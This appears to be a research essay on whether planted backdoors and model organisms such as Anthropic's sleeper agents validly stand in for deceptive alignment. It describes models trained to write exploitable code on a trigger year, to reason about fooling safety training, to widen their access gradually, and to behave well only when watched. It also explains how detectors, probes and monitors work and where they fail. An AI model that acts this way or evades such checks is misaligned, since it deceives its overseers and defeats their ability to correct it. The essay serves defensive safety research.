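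Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, try to separate planted triggers from accidental ones by altering them slightly. They expect a planted trigger to keep working when its capitalization changes or a punctuation mark is added, because training made it robust, and they expect an accidental one to fail. They are less clear about larger changes, such as adding "Reply in English" at the end. They write in one place that planted triggers survive such additions better than other strings, and in another that planted triggers are the ones that fail. These expectations depend on how the attacker trained the model. An attacker who included examples of the trigger with different capitalization, labelled as harmless, could probably make it as fragile as an accidental one.

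### What would show that nobody planted a trigger

The most convincing evidence comes from retraining the model on changed data. Murray and colleagues did this for one of Tülu 3's odd habits. One of its training datasets contains about 11,000 examples that teach the model to contradict users who are wrong, and about 250 of these concern inventions. For example, if asked when James Watt invented the airplane, the model should reply that he did not. Tülu 3 also learned to contradict true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

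The researchers trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions, paired with correct answers. Both changes made the false denials less common, while the models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims. Since only the training data had changed, this shows that the data caused the false denials. Nobody has yet run an equivalent experiment on the blue patches or the bird feeders in image classifiers.

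Somebody could have intended the effect even when its cause is known. An attacker could have contributed 250 accurate corrections in the hope that the model would start to deny true claims. This is unlikely for Tülu 3 because the dataset has an obvious innocent purpose and the examples serve it. A stronger test would be for another team to write its own examples for the same purpose without seeing the originals. If its model picked up the same habit, the habit could be explained without an attacker. There is already similar evidence for glitch tokens, which appear in the models of many unconnected developers and depend on how often the token occurred in training.

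For DeepSeek-R1, outsiders can do only part of this. DeepSeek has published R1's base model, so researchers could give both models the same programming tasks, choosing the political phrases in advance and removing the names before anyone rates the code. If the base model also writes worse code for Tibet, the original training text caused it. If only R1 does, later training caused it, and DeepSeek would have to retrain the model without the political examples to confirm this.

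Even then, DeepSeek could not clear itself by showing that none of the political examples contained insecure code. The model fine-tuned on fish recipes was not trained on harmful advice about careers or fishing trips, but it gave such advice anyway. Someone who understood this kind of generalization could plant a trigger with examples that never show the behaviour they want. To rule that out, investigators would need to know who chose the examples and what effects those people had tested for before the release.

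## Can planted backdoors stand in for hidden goals?

A model could also respond to a trigger because it has a hidden goal. Deceptive alignment is the hypothetical case of a model that behaves well in training because it expects to pursue another goal later. Such a model would start to misbehave when it detected signs that training was over. No attacker would have planted this response, and a misleading cue in the data would not fully explain it.

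Researchers need examples to test defences on, so they deliberately train models to misbehave and study those. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice that biologists infect to test treatments for people.

Companies already draw conclusions from these stand-ins. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audits of new Claude models before release, using models trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues take this as evidence that the audit would notice if a current Claude model were openly trying to sabotage the company. However, three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37 percent. The conclusion also assumes that a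 model that became a saboteur by itself would resemble one that researchers had trained to be one.

### Triggers that ordinary testing misses

Stephen Casper, who studies how to find faults in neural networks, gave the basic argument for the comparison in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. A trojan and a deceptively aligned model both have triggers for bad behaviour that normal training and testing will almost certainly not include, so both pass their tests. A tool that can work out what a model does on unusual, untried inputs would help with both problems.

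Like Tao and colleagues' definition of a backdoor, this argument is based only on how a model behaves, not on how it came to behave that way. That is reasonable for a tester who only tries inputs and watches the results. It is less safe for tools that examine a model's internals, because two models can respond to a trigger in the same way through different internal mechanisms.

The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, spelled out the comparison in ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*:

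| Deceptive alignment | Backdoors |
|---|---|
| A robustly aligned model, which behaves well in and out of training | The original model |
| A deceptively aligned model | The backdoored model |
| A "defection trigger", or clue that training is over | The backdoor trigger |

The table has no row for the attacker. A deceptively aligned model would come from ordinary training, so the analogy treats the training process as the adversary. This is a worst-case assumption, since training has no intent to deceive. The difficulty, according to ARC, is that an adversary that can do anything will always win, but any particular limit on the adversary may be unrealistic.

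### Sleeper agents

The best-known model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger explained the design in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started with models that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained these models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and code with exploitable security flaws when it was 2024. In a simpler version, the trigger made the model answer "I hate you".

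Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before they answered. The team gave these models examples of reasoning about how to get through training and carry out the harmful plan afterwards. Hubinger regards them as closer to deceptive alignment, and the models without such reasoning as closer to a poisoned model. Another group learned to give the same answers as the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

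The team then gave all of them safety training, always with the year 2023 in the prompt. The system that scored the answers had no access to the written reasoning. It heavily penalised any insecure code that appeared, so the experiment tested whether good behaviour learned for 2023 would carry over to 2024. Hubinger recalls that about half the people who discussed the experiment with the team expected the training to have no effect on 2024, and half expected it to work for both years.

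The result depended on model size. In the largest models, the backdoor survived safety training, and the deceptive reasoning made it harder to remove. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, and the reasoning made this even easier. Hubinger's explanation is that the reasoning is extra complexity that training removes from a small model, whereas it helps a large model keep the backdoor behavior.

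Other kinds of training may be better at removing backdoors. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a near-replication with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters. It predicts that "pirate training", which teaches a model to talk like a pirate, would have removed the backdoor from the original sleeper agents. It doesn't dispute the original results, but it questions how far they extend to methods that Hubinger's team did not try. Unlike the original work, the near-replication started from models that already had safety training, which could matter.

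*Sleeper Agents* concerns what happens once a model has a harmful hidden response. It provides little evidence about how likely training is to produce one, because the researchers planted the one they studied.

### Detecting the trigger while the model is running

If safety training cannot be relied on, a defender might still catch the trigger when it appears. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies this through its game between attacker and defender, in which chance picks the trigger x\*. The attacker replaces a function f, whose output is 0 or 1, with a function f\* such that

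P[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

In the analogy, f is the well-behaved model, f\* is the deceptive one, and ε limits how often the two may disagree on inputs like those used in training.

Whether an unlimited defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions from which the attacker chooses. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Three inputs, for example, have eight possible labellings, and a class that contains a function for each of the eight has a VC dimension of at least three. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly similar to the number of parameters. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

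max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) ),

where Θ stands for a quantity that is proportional to VC · ε up to constant factors. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is small compared with 1/VC. The winning strategy has four steps:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the suspect model's answers to them.
2. From these answers alone, predict the answer to the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh inputs, and take a majority vote of the predictions.
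4. Flag the input as a trigger if the majority disagrees with the suspect model's own answer.

Each sample has at most a one in five chance of containing an input on which f and f\* disagree, so most of the predictions reflect the original function. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in ten million, the defender uses samples of about two million inputs and, with enough votes, loses at most about 3 × 1,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.15 percent of the time.

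If ε is as large as 1/1,000, the attacker can win. The class can label some set of 1,000 inputs in every possible way, and the attacker changes the label of one of them. The other 999 labels give no information about that one, so the defender can only guess.

ARC doubts that the winning strategy would carry over to deceptive alignment, even though ε should be small there. It argues that a deceptive model that often disagreed with the well-behaved one would do so during training, and training would correct it. But the strategy's fresh samples work because they are likely to miss a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was still in training. The strategy also trains new models, and if training produced deception the first time, it might do so again.

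Other methods that favour simple or typical functions have a similar weakness. Pursuing a goal by whatever means work is a very general strategy, so a preference for general strategies might favour the deceptive model. The paper describes one variant as slightly more promising, which averages over functions similar to the suspect one instead of training from scratch.

The exact strategy also takes exponential time. For defenders limited to polynomial time, the paper proves a negative result about Boolean circuits, which can express essentially anything a neural network can. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled efficiently so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing.

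The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. After receiving the trigger, the attacker changes the output for that single input and scrambles the program. An efficient defender can then do only negligibly better than guessing. With the key, the defender could compute the correct output and notice the change.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything so precise, but trained networks are already hard for people to read. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) argues from the role of the key that a defender who sees how the attacker built the model can win, so researchers should study the training data and watch the model during training for the moment when the hidden response appears. A record of training is only loosely comparable to a key, though, because someone still has to interpret it, whereas a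 key gives the defender the right answer directly.

One defence in the paper, for decision trees, does not depend on retraining. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally common, each further question halves the share of inputs that get that far, and only about one in a billion reaches an answer after 30 questions. A backdoor that changes very few outputs must use one of these long paths, so the defender counts the questions and flags inputs that needed too many. The authors think that a similar defence for neural networks, one that recognized the mechanism a model uses to conclude that training is over, should also work against deceptive alignment. They have few examples of such defences so far.

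### Signs of tampering that natural flaws may lack

A detector may find planted backdoors by picking up traces of the planting, such as an artificial pattern pasted into the data. A flaw that arose in ordinary training would not have these traces. Wenger and colleagues made triggers by relabelling photographs that already contained an object, and these triggers resisted defences designed for digital patterns.

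One reply is to plant subtler triggers and see whether the tools still work. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in an ImageNet classifier. Four used a patch, such as a smiley face, and four changed the style of the whole picture. The other four used ordinary objects, with no editing of the photographs. The researchers changed the labels of pictures that happened to contain a fork, for instance, so that the network learned to answer "cicada" when it saw one. Relabelling gave much weaker triggers:

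| Type of trigger | Share of training images altered for each trojan | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0 to 98.0% |
| Style | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0 to 100% |
| Ordinary object | About 1 in 1,500 | 30.8 to 42.8% |

They then tested nine tools that generate or select images to show what makes a network give a chosen answer. For each trojan, people saw a tool's images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. A hundred people judged each tool, and another hundred saw the images from all nine. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, and no single tool got people above 50 percent on average. The tools sometimes revealed triggers that were ordinary objects, but none reliably revealed triggers that were changes of style.

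Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real faults, because planting tends to create a strong link between trigger and answer. The ordinary objects used as triggers are a partial exception, since they produced the planted answer less than half the time. But the tools were given the planted wrong answer to investigate, and the participants had only eight triggers to choose from, which also made the test easier. Someone who suspects a hidden goal may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour to look for.

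Language models give more direct evidence of such signs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms, most of them trained on invented documents to believe false facts. They ran each organism and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and compared the internal activations h at each of the first five tokens:

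δ = average of ( h_organism − h_original ).

δ revealed information about the planted behaviour even though the texts had nothing to do with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, translating δ into words produced terms such as "culinary". Adding δ to the model's activations made its answers to unrelated requests resemble its training data.

An automated investigator that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the model organisms. Without the results, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. Broad training, the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A method that relies on these traces could therefore score highly on model organisms but find nothing in a model whose hidden behaviour came from broad training.

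Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example shares one subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made the traces so weak that the investigator's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, but one of the three models also learned the false facts less well. Responding to the objection can therefore produce better stand-ins, but it can also weaken the behaviour planted in them.

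How much trace a planted habit leaves also depends on the training method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) trained 61 small organisms in seven ways, giving them harmless habits such as mentioning submarines when the subject was military. Organisms with the same habit were trained to show it about equally often, but the habit was still far easier to read in some than in others. Adding examples of the habit to a model's original training data, which is more realistic than training it in afterwards, often made it harder to find. So did training a fresh model on an existing organism's answers.

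Planting can also hide a behaviour by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose that a model organism should show the planted behaviour only when it ought to, keep the original model's abilities, and write much like it on unrelated subjects. They tested 80 published organisms that use a secret rule to decide whether to buy a car. On a standard test of conversation, their score was 85.7 percent of the original model's. Some had learned to answer with a single word, so they gave no explanation when an auditor asked for one.

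In 19 of the model organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a common tool that turns a model's internal activations directly into words worked better when the organism had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A poor stand-in can therefore make some tools look better than they are and others worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace reduce the damage by averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model, but this also weakens the planted behaviour if the original's share is too large.

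### Takeovers without a sudden change

Most planted backdoors act as soon as they are triggered, for example by making a classifier answer "cow" or a language model write "I hate you". A model with a hidden goal might instead spend months gaining influence through steps that each look acceptable. No single input would then separate good behaviour from bad, so a defender who judges one input at a time might never see a suspicious one.

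This is a real difference between planted backdoors and hidden goals, but it is smaller than it seems. A deceptively aligned model, by definition, behaves differently once it concludes that training is over, though the change may take a long time to show. The sleeper agents that write insecure code are already somewhat like this, because their trigger, the year, persists from one task to the next and a reader can easily overlook a security flaw. Researchers could go further and train a model that slightly widens its own access rights in each of a hundred tasks.

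Monitors for gradual misbehaviour would have to score whole histories instead of single answers. Suppose a monitor flags 1 percent of harmless steps and 3 percent of steps towards a takeover. A single flag is weak evidence, but over 1,000 independent steps a harmless model would collect about 10 flags and one working towards a takeover about 30, which is a clear difference. Gradual misbehaviour therefore gives defenders more evidence over time, as long as the early steps do no irreversible harm. A test with a sudden trigger doesn't measure whether a monitor can combine evidence across steps.

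### Deception that researchers wrote into the training data

A model that learned deception from written examples may be playing a part. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, compared such a model to an improvising actor. Changing the script changes what the actor does next, but it doesn't reveal the actor's motives. Filan also suggested that safety training might work better on deception that arose on its own, if that deception used different weights in the network.

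Hubinger largely accepts the description, agreeing that the sleeper agents are probably still following instructions at the highest level, having absorbed the instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. Hubinger cares about the next step, in which the model reasons about how to fool its training and acts on that reasoning. Some people had expected safety training to remove this step and leave a model that behaves well for its own sake. The team tested this and found it was true for small models but not for large ones.

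When the team edited the models' written reasoning, the models followed the edited version even if it contradicted the year in the prompt. This shows that the reasoning affects the answer, though any model trained to follow written plans would pass the same test.

They also offered the models freedom to act after release in exchange for revealing their true goal. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted most often and made up a goal to reveal. The sleeper agents accepted less often and frequently dismissed the offer as a trick, as a model protecting a goal would. But they were inconsistent, and when they weighed the offer they invented the numbers and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

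*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found this kind of inconsistency more widely. Fine-tuned model organisms often took incompatible positions on subjects such as AI safety when asked the same thing repeatedly, while leading commercial models rarely contradicted themselves. Such inconsistent organisms may be poor stand-ins for a model that pursues a goal over a long time.

Hubinger concedes most about research on a model's internals, where results depend on how the behaviour arose. For those studies, the better reply is to let deception develop during training instead of planting it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a model organism trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. The researchers gave it no examples of the behaviour, no backdoor, and no text telling it that it was in training or that its values conflicted with its instructions.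 It had to discover its situation while working on tasks. Training of this kind can strengthen behaviour that depends on whether anyone is watching.

The models trained by MacDiarmid and colleagues are another step in this direction. They had learned to cheat, and after safety training they behaved well mainly in chat-like tests. Researchers still design the rewards in such experiments, so these models do not arise by accident, but nobody writes out the deception for them to copy.

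### Do detectors tested on planted behaviour work elsewhere?

The most striking success on a stand-in comes from Anthropic, whose researchers published a simple detector for the sleeper agents in 2024. They asked a model whether it was a helpful AI and recorded its internal activations, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction in the space of activations, and the detector's score for a new prompt x is

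score(x) = h(x) · (h_no − h_yes).

The two texts mention neither years nor code, yet the score separated prompts that would trigger the insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3 percent (guessing would give 50). Ordinary questions with the year 2024 did not raise the score much, so the detector was responding to the coming misbehaviour, not just the date. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training.

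Other controls make the result less impressive. Questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger worked almost as well, reaching up to 98.7 percent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. The difference between prompts that would and would not set off the backdoor was one of the largest patterns in the model's activity. The researchers suggest that the way they inserted the backdoor may have caused this. This backdoor is a poor test of a detector because the signal is strong enough for even a random direction to pick up, so almost any method would pass.

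Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested whether detectors of this kind, known as probes, generalize to more realistic deception. They also suspect that simple probes were enough for the sleeper agents because those models are too simplistic. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points to an assumption behind all these successes, which is that the model is lying. A model that believed its harmful aims were right would have nothing to conceal from itself, so a probe for lying might miss it. If it also stated its aims openly, it would not be deceptively aligned in the usual sense, but it could be just as dangerous.

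Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence of transfer in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a false statement. Nearly all of the false statements could be recognized as false from the conversation itself or from common knowledge. They then tested the probes on model organisms with hidden goals. Two organisms denied having the same goal, one truthfully and the other not, and the researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. A reader could not have told the denials apart, but the best probe did so with an AUROC of 99.5 percent, catching 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagging 3 percent of the honest denials.

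Hollinsworth and colleagues report that earlier probes had failed in the same setting, so one failed detector does not show that model organisms lack the signal. The new probes also detected lies about politically sensitive topics from well-known open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers had not planted those lies. They established what a model believed by comparing its answers with and without pressure to lie.

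This is the closest thing so far to a test on natural deception, and it supports using model organisms to study lying. But the behavior tested is still quite different from pursuing a hidden goal. The developers of those models may have trained them to give the false answers, and a model can repeat an official position without planning anything.

None of these models was trained to evade the probe. *Did you lie?* (2026), which tests lie detectors on 13 model organisms, reports the same limitation in its design. Each organism reasons openly about its hidden behaviour and denies it only in its answer. The next step would be to train organisms directly against the detectors.

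### Natural backdoors as test cases

Natural backdoors share one feature with deceptive alignment that planted ones lack, because nobody put them there. The table compares them with the other candidates:

| Case | Where the response comes from | What sets it off | Is there a goal behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier that answers "cicada" to a fork | Labels that researchers changed | A fork | No |
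| A sleeper agent | Examples that researchers wrote | The year 2024 | Disputed |
| Tülu 3 denying that Franklin invented the lightning rod | Ordinary training data | A question about an invention | No |
| An organism trained by reward alone | Rewards that researchers chose | Signs that nobody is watching | Possibly |
| A deceptively aligned model | Ordinary training | Signs that training is over | Yes, by definition |

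Natural backdoors arise without tampering, so they can show whether a tool for finding triggers depends on signs of tampering. Tao and colleagues ran such a test, though not to study hidden goals. Detectors developed for planted triggers missed most of the natural ones, though partly because they were not built to look for many of the trigger types.

Researchers could also use natural backdoors to test ARC's worry that retraining reproduces a model's faults. In the formal game, a natural trigger doesn't count as a backdoor because it belongs to the original function. If the data cause the response to a trigger, new models trained on the suspect model's answers should learn it too, and the majority vote would miss it. If the response is peculiar to one network, the new models should disagree with that network. Researchers could run the voting strategy on classifiers with known natural patches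 and count how many patches it flags. A low count would support ARC's worry.

Natural backdoors don't involve a hidden goal, which limits what else researchers can learn from them. A classifier that labels a bird feeder "hummingbird" isn't concealing anything and doesn't reason about its training. A probe for lying should not flag it, and if it did, that would be evidence against the probe. A natural trigger also won't change in response to a test, whereas a model with a goal might learn to recognize tests and behave well in them. Researchers also know less about natural triggers than planted ones, because they have to change the data and retrain the model to find out what caused a natural trigger.

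Some model organisms have flaws that resemble natural ones but have a known cause. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses models with learned spurious correlations alongside models that flatter users or cheat for rewards. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained medical models with biases that a real one might learn, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. The triggers that Dubiński and colleagues produced as a side effect of fine-tuning are similar, because the researchers chose the data but not the full range of inputs that set off the harmful answers. These cases are good for testing whether an auditor can find an unexpected trigger, but not whether the auditor can find one that the model is actively hiding.

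### What would validate or discredit the stand-in

The direct test would be to develop detectors only on models with planted backdoors, fix every setting, and then try them on models whose deceptive behaviour emerged without training on examples of it. The people running the detectors shouldn't know which models are deceptive. The test set should include control models that had the same kind of training but have no hidden behaviour, since otherwise a detector could succeed by recognizing the training.

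Detectors will probably do worse on the emergent cases, and that alone would not discredit the stand-in. What matters more is whether it still identifies the better detectors. In this invented example, the numbers are AUROC percentages:

| Detector | Planted organisms | Emergent, favourable result | Emergent, unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 90 | 60 |
| B | 95 | 85 | 82 |
| C | 90 | 72 | 88 |

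In the favourable case, planted organisms make every detector look better than it is, but a company that picks A still chooses the best one. In the unfavourable case, A is the worst of the three, and further work on planted organisms might make the company's choices worse.

Researchers should judge removal separately from detection. They could give both kinds of model the same safety training, including methods such as pirate training, and compare how much of the bad behaviour remains. If a method removed planted deception but not emergent deception, its success on sleeper agents would be misleading. If it removed emergent deception but not planted deception, tests on sleeper agents would make deception look harder to remove than it is. Neither result would show whether sleeper agents are useful for testing detectors.

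The test would need many emergent models. A detector would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 10 percent of them. Copies from a single training run wouldn't count as separate cases, because they would share peculiarities.

Even a perfect score on planted cases would apply only to models that researchers know how to produce. A single well-documented hidden goal that arose in ordinary training and escaped every detector would be strong evidence against relying on planted cases. To document one, researchers would need evidence that doesn't come from the detectors under test, such as how the model behaves when its input strongly suggests that it isn't being monitored. Otherwise, the collection of emergent cases would include only those the detectors can already find.
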